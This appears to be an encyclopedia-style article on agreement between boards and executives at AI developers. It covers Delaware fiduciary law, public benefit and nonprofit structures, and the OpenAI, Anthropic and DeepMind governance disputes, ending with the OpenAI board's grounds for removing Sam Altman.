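# Agreement between boards and executives on goals and strategy at AI developers

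## What it means for a board and its executives to agree

Board–executive alignment is agreement between a company's directors and its senior managers on the company's goals, its strategy, the facts of its situation and who has the right to decide. The term is unrelated to the alignment of AI models, the technical work of getting a system to behave as people intend. The subject became widely known among developers of advanced AI in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days.

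A company's board of directors has legal authority over it, and its executives, the chief executive and the other senior officers, run it day to day. INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, a business-school commentary on the Altman affair, describes how owners and founders set the mission and find directors to take charge of it, and how the directors leave most or all of the execution to managers. One person may hold several of these roles, as Altman did when he was a founder, a director and the chief executive of OpenAI. Many directors with no job at the company work part-time and rely on management for their information, according to Schuett, Reuel and Carlier's *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023).

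The board's main power over the executives is its ability to choose and replace the chief executive. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes the usual cycle in the *G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023). Directors select the chief executive, sometimes with the help of a nomination committee. They guide the strategy, review the budget and set performance objectives, then check that the executives act consistently with what the board approved. They replace the chief executive when necessary, and should plan the succession in advance.

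A board can dismiss a chief executive without the votes of a majority of its members. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, more than half of the directors make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. If four directors on a board of six meet, three of them can remove the chief executive, unless the company's own documents set a higher threshold. The holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove directors, with or without cause.

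### Four things on which they can agree or differ

Suppose that a developer has trained a model far stronger than anything it has sold before. The chief executive believes that a rival will release something similar within two weeks, and wants to release first. The safety team wants six more weeks of testing. Real developers face this kind of pressure. Schuett and colleagues recall that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

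Directors and executives may differ over **goals**, meaning what the company is for. Beating a rival to market is worth a good deal in itself if the company exists to make money for its owners, but if it exists to benefit humanity, being first matters only so far as humanity gains from it.

A director and a chief executive may share the goal of benefiting humanity and still differ over **strategy**. The chief executive might argue that a careful developer leading the field earns the revenue to pay for safety research, and that others copy its habits. The director might reply that an early launch will push a rival to hurry too, and that both companies will then test less.

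Two people with identical values can also vote differently solely because they disagree about the **facts**. They may disagree about whether a rival is really two weeks away, or whether a model failed to help testers plan a cyberattack because it can't or because the testers ran out of time. The executives have seen the raw results and talked to the engineers, while the directors may have seen only a summary.

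The last matter is **authority**. The chief executive may regard a launch as an operating decision to report to the board afterwards, while the directors may think it needs their vote.

People do not always know which of these they are disagreeing about. A chief executive may think that a director who doubts the test results does not care whether the company survives. It helps to find out, because the remedies differ. More testing may show whether the model is dangerous, but it cannot show what the company should be for. Agreement about authority can also keep a modest disagreement over facts from becoming a struggle for control. If both sides accept that the launch is the board's decision, they can disagree about everything else and still reach a decision that both will abide by.

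### The duties of directors and officers

Most of the relevant law is that of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are incorporated. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code, the board either manages a company's business itself or directs the people who do, so executives act on authority the board has delegated. However, a company can allocate powers differently in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state, and AI developers have done so.

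Directors owe two fiduciary duties, which are duties that come with holding power on another's behalf. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and act diligently. The duty of loyalty requires them to serve the company rather than themselves or, the OECD adds, a parent company that controls it. Delaware's courts defer to the business judgement of directors who have met both duties, and the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* presents this policy as central to its corporate law. In the example, a director who votes to delay the launch and one who votes to go ahead can both have met their duties.

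Directors can meet their duty of care without checking everything themselves. Section 141(e) protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers. This is sensible, since no part-time director can rerun a safety evaluation, but it also means that a board can lawfully act on inaccurate information.

Officers have a duty that partly makes up for this. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), a case about the company's response to allegations of sexual harassment, established that officers must report upwards any credible warning signs within their areas of responsibility. Until then, according to Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non-Director Corporate Officers*, the state's courts had expressly recognised oversight duties only for directors. The court reasoned,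 according to the law firm Morris James, that officers run the company day to day and so may be better placed than directors to notice trouble. In the launch example, a head of safety who learned that the company was breaking the law would have to report it. The ruling gives less help with a merely worrying test result or a rumour about the rival's timetable, because a duty to report red flags is narrower than a duty to tell directors everything that would help them decide.

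### Ordinary company, public benefit corporation, nonprofit

The duties of care and loyalty leave open what end that loyalty should serve. This depends on a developer's legal form, and the leading AI developers have chosen different ones.

| | Ordinary company | Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors must pursue | Long-term value for stockholders | A balance between stockholders' money, the people whom the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit | The purpose in its founding documents |
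| Place of other interests | They count as a means to stockholder value | All three count in their own right | Revenue counts as a means to the purpose |
| Who can enforce this | Stockholders | Stockholders with at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less | Chiefly the state's attorney general |
| Example | Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Anthropic; OpenAI Group PBC | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints OpenAI Group's directors |

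The balancing duty in sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* is loose. A director satisfies it by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless the decision is so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no separate duty to the intended beneficiaries, so a member of the public cannot sue them for balancing interests badly. Anthropic's description of this corporate form as giving its board "legal latitude" is roughly accurate.

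Courts have rarely tested the balance. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery issued its first written ruling on what PBC directors owe when control changes hands. MPower Financing, a student-loan company, was running short of cash, and a committee of its directors accepted a financing that let two existing lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85% (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). Other stockholders sued, relying on the rule that directors who sell control must seek the highest value reasonably available. The court dismissed the claim, holding that this rule does not bind a PBC's directors because a duty to balance is inconsistent with a duty to maximise price. The stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested and had attacked only its search for a better price, so the court did not have to examine how the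 directors weighed the other interests. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to, and still finds the case law scarce.

A nonprofit's directors have no stockholders' interests to weigh against its purpose. OpenAI combines a nonprofit with a public benefit corporation (PBC). When it restructured in 2025, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the terms on which the state would not object. The nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit. The commercial company has the same mission but, as a PBC, would ordinarily balance it against stockholders' interests. On safety and security, however, its directors must consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had objected to mere balancing, attributes this clause to the demands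 of the attorneys general. Some people sit on both boards and must take yearly training on their duties in each role.

A company's legal form changes which arguments a director can use about the launch. At an ordinary company, a director who wants to wait has to argue that a disaster would cost the stockholders more in the long run than the delay. A PBC director can cite harm to strangers directly, though a colleague can just as properly cite the lost revenue. At OpenAI Group, directors can consider the lost revenue only if the launch is an ordinary commercial question rather than a safety one, so its classification may matter a great deal. The memorandum leaves less room to dispute the classification, because it counts every decision of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee as a safety matter.

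### Whether anything requires agreement

Delaware's rules on directors and officers, and its rules on public benefit corporations (PBCs), do not require a board and its executives to agree. They allow for disagreement by providing for majority votes, resignations and removals. The closest they come to requiring agreement is section 366 of the Delaware Code, under which a PBC must send its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the objectives the board has set for the public benefit, the standards by which it measures progress, and an assessment of the results. A board that does this properly has told its executives what the mission means for the next two years, though the executives do not have to think the board is right.

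In practice, a board needs agreement because it directs the company through other people, who must know what it wants and act on it.

Under Principle B of the Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code* (2024), the board should set the company's purpose, values and strategy, and check that these are consistent with one another and with the company's culture. If it finds that behaviour in the business does not fit them, it should seek assurance that management has corrected the problem. The code also recommends that the chair ensure directors receive accurate, timely and clear information, and that the company publish a written division of responsibilities between the chair, the chief executive, the board and its committees. The OECD reports that companies in some jurisdictions have found it useful to state which responsibilities belong to the board and which to management.

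These codes recommend a mostly one-way agreement, in which executives act consistently with what the board has approved but the board need not adopt the executives' opinions. Under the British code, non-executive directors should offer "constructive challenge" and meet without the executives present. The minutes should record any concerns they have about the management of the company that they cannot resolve, and a non-executive director who resigns over such concerns should explain them to the chair in writing. The OECD treats objective judgement, independent of management, as essential to the board's work.

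None of this legally binds the AI developers. The British code covers companies in certain London listing categories, which must apply its principles but may depart from its detailed provisions if they explain why. The OECD's principles are recommendations. These documents are useful mainly as a record of what experienced people think a working relationship between a board and its executives needs.

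### What the missions leave undecided

A board that wants its executives to agree on goals will usually begin with the mission. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares the missions of three developers. Google DeepMind's is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", where artificial general intelligence (AGI) means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Lévesque finds these aspirations remarkably similar for companies with such different legal structures, and argues that all three resolve tensions in favour of financial interest.

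Whether or not that is fair, the wordings do little to prevent it. In the launch example, "responsibly" might mean six more weeks of tests or a prompt release with good monitoring. Anthropic's "long-term" gives a director some reason to give less weight to a two-week lead, but the chief executive can answer that long-term influence depends on staying ahead. OpenAI's wording does not commit it to building AGI first, or at all, because the company would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others bring about the same result.

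The wording of a company's mission can also change. Anthropic's original 2021 certificate, quoted in Willison (2026), referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Elsewhere, Anthropic has given its mission as ensuring "a safe transition through transformative AI", which makes safety more central than the certificate does. OpenAI changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and Fortune (2026) reports that the 2025 form dropped every reference to safety. A tax form, unlike a certificate of incorporation, is not a governing document, but directors who must consider only the mission when they decide on safety would find those decisions easier if the mission mentioned safety.

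OpenAI's Charter, a separate statement of principles, is more detailed but still leaves room for disagreement. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter also says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. So when a rival pulls ahead, one director could cite the Charter to argue for speeding up and another to argue for stopping to help. Which director is right depends on whether the rival is value-aligned and how close it is to building AGI, but the Charter doesn't specify who decides either question.

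INSEAD Knowledge calls the assistance clause strange and doubts that any board could apply it, because experts disagree about what AGI is. It also argues that no six people have the range of experience to decide how fast such a technology should develop for all humanity, and that industry bodies or governments should take up the question. That may be right, but until they do, each company's directors and executives have to work out for themselves what the mission requires of the next release.

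## Why directors and executives at AI developers come to differ

People can interpret a company's mission differently for years without trouble, as long as the company never has to make a major decision. Between 2017 and 2021, OpenAI and DeepMind had to make several such decisions about who would pay for computing, who would control the results and who could stop a product. People who had joined with similar aims fell out over these decisions, and some now run rival companies.

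Elon Musk was a director of OpenAI and its main donor, Dario Amodei was one of its executives, and DeepMind's founders ran a subsidiary of Google, so none of these disputes was between a whole board and a whole management. But they concerned the same issues that divide boards from executives, and the OpenAI disputes shaped the company whose board dismissed Altman in 2023.

### The cost of computing, and Musk's exit

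OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, mainly from Musk, who also ran Tesla. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin report, in a Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima, that Musk asked two of the other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, for a spreadsheet of what each employee had contributed. Between 10% and 20% of the staff of 60 then lost their jobs.

Early in 2018, Musk asked to run OpenAI himself. He suggested that he could own most of a new for-profit arm, or that Tesla could absorb OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused. Musk left the board that February, citing a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work, though journalists later attributed his departure to the struggle over control.

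Directors and executives can differ on goals, strategy, facts or authority, and here they differed on authority. Musk and the other founders could not agree on who would control a for-profit arm, though both sides were open to having one. Musk had proposed one, and the others created one a year later. Musk's seat on a nonprofit board carried no shares, but his money gave him practical power, and he wanted formal authority to match. His exit left the other founders in charge and short of funds. He later sued over OpenAI's turn towards profit, and in 2026 a jury found that the claims came too late.

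In The Atlantic in September 2026, the journalist Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for the book *The AGI Chronicles*, described one early idea for replacing the money. According to 龙's Chinese summary of the article, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, five people recalled a "Countries Plan" to auction rights to OpenAI's future AGI among governments. Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that governments would eventually take such a technology out of private hands, so OpenAI might as well sell it early and spend the proceeds on research. A second summary, 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), traces the plan to a milder proposal for an international consortium that would share the gains and manage the risks.

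Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected in a December 2017 email that the plan would worsen an arms race and destroy the organisation's moral legitimacy. He considered resigning. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country. Whichever account is right, the mission could not have settled the argument, because both sides could appeal to it. Brockman and Sutskever could argue that a lab needs money to benefit anyone, and Amodei could argue that a lab paid by a few governments no longer works for humanity as a whole.

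### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI eventually raised money from investors. Its founders had concluded that they could not compete without far more capital, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review. In 2019 they set up a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, beneath the nonprofit, moved employees into it and gave them equity.

Several terms protected OpenAI's mission. Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they had put in. One subsidiary's agreement required it to put the nonprofit's purposes ahead of maximising profit. OpenAI also promised that licences to AGI would benefit the nonprofit and humanity rather than the investors. Its website advised people to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

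The cap on returns was a weak restraint on investors. At the full multiple, an investor who put in $10 million could take out $1 billion, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. Below the cap, investors had the usual reasons to want more revenue sooner. The nonprofit's board kept formal control, but Gadinis (2026), in slides for a class on corporate law and AI, adds "until investors overwhelm it".

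While OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, Amodei worried that the contract would endanger the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. The most likely way to keep that promise was to let the other project acquire OpenAI, so he insisted that Microsoft should have no veto over an acquisition. According to 龙's summary, Altman replied that Microsoft would not accept this, and Amodei came to believe that Altman had conceded the point, or never raised it, and then lied. 量子位 reports that Altman does not remember the dispute.

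Altman and Brockman saw taking investors' money as a strategy for reaching an unchanged goal. Amodei thought commercialisation betrayed OpenAI's original aim of working free from any need to generate financial returns, so the disagreement was about goals. The restructuring solved the shortage of money but did not resolve this disagreement. It also gave Microsoft and the employees a financial interest in how the board used its powers.

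### The departure of Anthropic's founders

Musk's exit had also left it unclear who ran OpenAI. Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever after the layoffs, and Amodei stayed because Altman promised that those two would not be in charge. Amodei later learned that Altman had told them they could dismiss Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job. Only the board could choose OpenAI's leader, whatever Altman promised privately, but the promises left each man with a different idea of his own position.

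Altman tried again in November 2019. He made Amodei vice president of research and emailed the board the terms. Amodei would report directly to Altman, receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and stop denigrating projects he did not believe in. According to To Vima, the truce lasted a few months.

By then OpenAI was growing from a research lab into a business with customers, and an agreement about rank and credit did not cover the new decisions. When the company began testing its language model GPT-3 with outside customers, Amodei asked Altman which customers it had approved. He received a list, and later found a longer one. 量子位 reports that he suspected management had bypassed its own approval process to reach the market faster.

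A disagreement about facts lay behind this. According to *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI, Amodei and his allies differed fundamentally from Altman and the other executives over how seriously to take the possibility that AI might devastate civilisation. No experiment available in 2020 could have settled the question. A few weeks' delay to a product will seem a worthwhile precaution to someone who thinks the risk is real, and needless obstruction by a colleague to someone who doubts it.

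Each side also came to doubt the other's motives. A former colleague recalled that Amodei would quickly win arguments by declaring a course of action morally right on grounds of safety, which infuriated people outside the safety team. Managers suspected him of using safety to take over decisions. He thought they would drop any safety measure that got in the way of revenue, and in 2019 he wrote to colleagues that commercial pressure might well wipe out the progress they had made.

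Altman and Amodei split over authority. Late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay at OpenAI. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. According to Roose, he also demanded that the safety team be able to veto new products. Reporting to the board would have let the directors hear from their head of research without going through Altman, and the veto would have taken the final decision on releases away from Altman. Amodei expected OpenAI to refuse the veto but hoped that asking for it would force a compromise.

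OpenAI refused, and lawyers negotiated the split, which the departing group called "the Divorce". The group had a few weeks to recruit colleagues and promised not to poach any for a year after that. They could take some internal research documents, and both sides agreed not to disparage each other in public. In December 2020 Amodei told an all-staff video meeting that he and six others were leaving to found a safety-focused organisation, which became Anthropic. Within moments, OpenAI cut off their access to the call, their email and their laptops.

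Safety was not the only reason for the split. According to To Vima, Amodei was also angry that nobody had told him about a meeting with Barack Obama, and he fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project. The published accounts rely heavily on the memories of people who are now competitors, and they conflict in places. In one episode, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, a senior manager, of plotting against him and, by their account, then denied having said so. According to reporting quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior".

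The board played little part in the quarrel, by this account. It received Altman's email about the promotion and, if his suspicion was right, staff complaints about him. One director, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Daniela Amodei, which would have made it hard for him to judge the dispute neutrally. To Vima describes no attempt by the directors to settle it. OpenAI lost much of its research leadership, and as far as is known, the board had not decided any of the questions that divided the company.

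### Races and growth after the split

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished "market" companies, which hope to improve the world by selling useful products, from "public-good" companies, which study the technology's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

Anthropic's founders planned a laboratory of about 50 people and estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. By late 2026 the company had thousands of employees and, by Parekh's count in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026), $895 billion in computing commitments, compared with $750 billion at OpenAI. A company of that size cannot be run on an understanding among seven friends, so the founders have had to revisit whatever they had agreed in 2021 about how commercial it should be, this time with investors, customers and suppliers involved.

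Their departure also gave OpenAI a new competitor. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who heads the model-testing company Arena, said in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* that people now expect each company to follow the other's releases with one of its own. So the departure ended an argument about caution at OpenAI but added to the pressure on both companies to move quickly. Either company's chief executive can now truthfully tell the board that a delay will let the other get ahead.

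### DeepMind's bid for autonomy

DeepMind's founders secured funding early by selling the company to Google in 2014. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), a report on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, the sale gave them a parent with plenty of cash, which OpenAI and Anthropic still have to look for. Google covered DeepMind's large losses and gained an owner's authority over the company.

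In *How to think about the AI gods*, a digest of Roose's book, VandeHei (2026) writes that Hassabis had expected scientists and world leaders to govern the laboratory that developed advanced AI, and the public to see the technology only after it had solved the big problems. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence, and one of their suggestions was a legal structure like a nonprofit's, according to TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

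Google ended the talks over DeepMind's independence in 2021. Fudzilla reported that Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over, and that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications. The two sides had failed to agree on who should have authority over DeepMind. The founders had no shares left to outvote Google, so they gave in and stayed. Even if Google promised to use its power carefully, a board made up mainly of its own executives could not give DeepMind the independence its founders had asked for.

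Promises made when a company is sold may also weaken as the business changes. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a 2026 commentary, says that Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that its technology would not be used for military purposes, and that Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons.

Competition with OpenAI and Anthropic then changed what Google wanted from the laboratory. Google reorganised DeepMind to release products faster, and Hassabis seemed uninterested in discussing them when a reporter met him in June 2026, according to Semafor's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*. In August he stopped running DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and told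 staff that the mission had not changed, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported.

It is not clear that Google pushed Hassabis out. He told staff he had decided to hand over daily operations to concentrate on the larger questions around AGI. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) cites an engineer who said the company had been moving reporting lines away from him for some time. Google disputed that power was shifting to its California headquarters and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. That autonomy still depends on Google's consent, and DeepMind's founders had tried to change that.

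### Whether profit displaces a mission

Some scholars see cases like these as examples of "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a good price for a clean company, intending to make it more profitable by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who foresee this make the company pollute to avoid losing it to the bidder. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximise profit.

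*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from shareholders but gave large profit interests to skilled employees and suppliers of computing, whom they could not do without. Neither company had many small shareholders when the note appeared, so it attributes the pressure for profit to these groups, which it calls "superstakeholders". They want profit as shareholders do, and they can also cripple the company by leaving or by withholding its servers. In February 2024 OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. A board that wants to slow down therefore faces employees whose savings could suffer if it does.

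The note presents its reading of its main example, Altman's return in 2023, as speculation. The earlier disputes fit the theory only in part. Musk sought control of OpenAI before it had any investors to satisfy. In 2020 some of OpenAI's most valuable employees used their bargaining power to resist commercial pressure, and left when they lost. The dispute at DeepMind did not require any drift, because an ordinary company already owned the lab.

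OpenAI replies that neither donations nor capped profits could cover the enormous cost of developing AGI, so raising capital was part of pursuing the mission. The figures support this, since Musk gave about $44 million over several years, while Microsoft's first investment was $1 billion. The note accepts much of this argument. It considers bonds that a company would not have to repay if it met its social goals, but concedes that few investors would buy them. Anthropic's founders had objected to commercialisation and then found that they needed the same kind of money, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI could have stayed small.

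However, a need for capital does not justify every concession made to get it. Amodei's complaint about Microsoft concerned one term of the contract, and OpenAI could in principle have taken the money and kept the promise in its Charter. The reply also holds only if a developer must build the most capable models to benefit humanity. A director who thinks that safety research or advice to governments would do more good has no reason to accept that the mission requires the spending on computing.

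Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard attribute the conflict to the companies' original arrangement with investors. According to the abstract on LexBlog, their 2026 paper argues that OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from people who want profit, then let self-appointed guardians decide how much of it to give up. They find only one precedent, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever's ownership, and judge that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. A single case from another industry is weak evidence about AI developers, but the conflict they describe exists from the first investment, even if nobody's values change.

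## What the OpenAI board knew before it removed Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board existed to hold the company to its mission, regardless of what investors and staff wanted. To do that, the directors had to know what the company was doing, and most of what they knew came from Altman and the people who reported to him. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, told a court in 2026 that the arrangement depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. She testified that by the time the board removed Altman, "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

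### How directors depend on executives

A part-time director sees a company mainly through board papers and meetings. Executives write the papers, propose the agenda and decide which employees present. If they leave out a problem, the directors may never notice, because a quarter with unreported problems looks much like a quarter without any. A director who doubts an answer can ask for the document behind it, but only if they know it exists, and the employee who fetches it probably reports to the chief executive.

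Directors can also talk to staff without going through the chief executive. Even when the chief executive is honest, this unsettles employees, who start to wonder whether the board is about to change the leadership. Directors therefore tend to wait until they are already suspicious.

OpenAI's outside directors had few casual chances to learn what was going on at the company. Ilya Sutskever, who was chief scientist and a director in 2023, testified under oath in October 2025 that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. He believed that another director, Helen Toner, lived in Washington at least part of the time, and he had not spoken to either of them often in 2023 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, posted online by a reader).

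David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, told the 2026 jury that a nonprofit's board has a particular responsibility to evaluate the chief executive's work. Directors most need a source of information other than the chief executive for this task, because he would otherwise supply the evidence for his own appraisal.

### From nine directors to six

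OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. The investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left that year, and the board had not filled their seats by November. The remaining members were Altman, Sutskever, Brockman (the chair), and three independent directors: McCauley, Toner, and Adam D'Angelo. Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, and D'Angelo was the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

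OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. This took five votes on a board of nine and four on a board of six. The board of six had four directors besides Altman and Brockman, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote to remove Altman. Sutskever supplied most of the written case against Altman and then voted to remove him.

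Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He would not call it planning, because it had not seemed feasible until other directors left. When a lawyer asked what he had been waiting for, he answered that he wanted a board majority "not obviously friendly with Sam".

### The memos

Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). After some discussion, the independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots. He thought D'Angelo had most likely made the request.

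Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. In April 2026, the New Yorker described a dossier of about 70 pages containing internal messages, documents and photographs. The extra pages may be a separate memo Sutskever wrote about Brockman. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the magazine also drew on memos by Dario Amodei, so complaints of this kind went back at least to 2020.

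Most or all of Sutskever's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She later testified that her complaint was about Altman saying one thing to one person and the opposite to another. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she also accused him of undermining her at work and sometimes deceiving her. Toner said in 2024 that two executives had told the board about "psychological abuse" by Altman and backed up their complaints with documents.

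Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email. He feared a leak, and he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He may have been right, but the secrecy also made the memo hard to check. In it, he suggested that the directors talk to senior staff such as Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had done so, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about following up on the memo. When the lawyer asked why he had not spoken to several of the people he named as witnesses, he replied, "It didn't occur to me."

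Some of the claims had passed through several people before they reached the board. The memo alleged that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman ran before OpenAI, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who heard it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has since said that it asked Altman to choose between the two jobs and did not fire him. The memo also alleged that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, and Sutskever had not checked that with Brockman either.

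Other episodes were better supported. One charge of lying concerned Jakub Pachocki, a leading researcher. When the lawyer asked what the lie had been, Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. In another section, Sutskever complained that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. A sympathetic reader could see both as the behavior of a manager who hated to disappoint people. Even on that reading, the directors had a problem, because a chief executive who tells each colleague what they want to hear may well do the same with the board.

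Sutskever told the jury that he had talked with Murati about removing Altman "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The board chose her as interim chief executive, but she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification after they removed him. The directors seem to have assumed that Murati, who had witnessed Altman's conduct, also supported his dismissal. Nobody has produced evidence that she agreed to it beforehand.

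### What the directors said Altman had kept from them

The independent directors had grievances of their own. Toner described three in a May 2024 podcast interview, and each concerned something that documents could in principle confirm or refute.

Toner said that nobody had told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. She repeated this in court in 2026, testifying that the directors learned of it from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Zilis, who was on the board at the time, told the jury that the directors "voiced extreme concern" about a release without "any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness in his lawsuit, but her evidence agrees with Toner's on this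 point.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board when Altman returned, replied in May 2024 that the company had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a fair point about what people expected in 2022, but it does not address the complaint that the executives had decided by themselves that the launch was too small to mention to the board.

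Toner's second allegation was that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other AI companies under OpenAI's name. By the time she spoke, OpenAI had transferred the fund out of his control and called his ownership a temporary arrangement. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Altman about OpenAI's dealings with companies Altman had invested in. Altman replied that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and had recused himself where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice. If he meant to include the fund, his account contradicts Toner's, and the board's minutes, which OpenAI has not published, should show who is right.

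The third allegation was the most serious for a board concerned with safety. Toner said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about "the small number of formal safety processes" at OpenAI. In the winter of 2022, for example, Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on Altman. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

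A similar charge concerns a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared the model to skip the internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever's memo included the episode under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer. But Sutskever had never asked Kwon about it. By 2025 he could not say whether the model had been reviewed or whether Altman had wanted it to be, and he said he realized in hindsight that he "didn't know it".

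Murati's evidence is much stronger than Sutskever's on this point, because she heard what Altman said. But she may not have been present for whatever the lawyers told Altman, so an honest misunderstanding is possible. Schizer told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming that Musk's side would prove the facts.

Altman told the court that his firing came from miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and would not concede that the board had fired him for lying. When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so", according to DW.

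The complaint about ChatGPT is the best supported of the three. Two directors testified to it, and neither Taylor nor Summers denied the basic fact. But it was a year old by November 2023, so it cannot explain why the board acted when it did.

### The announcement and WilmerHale's review

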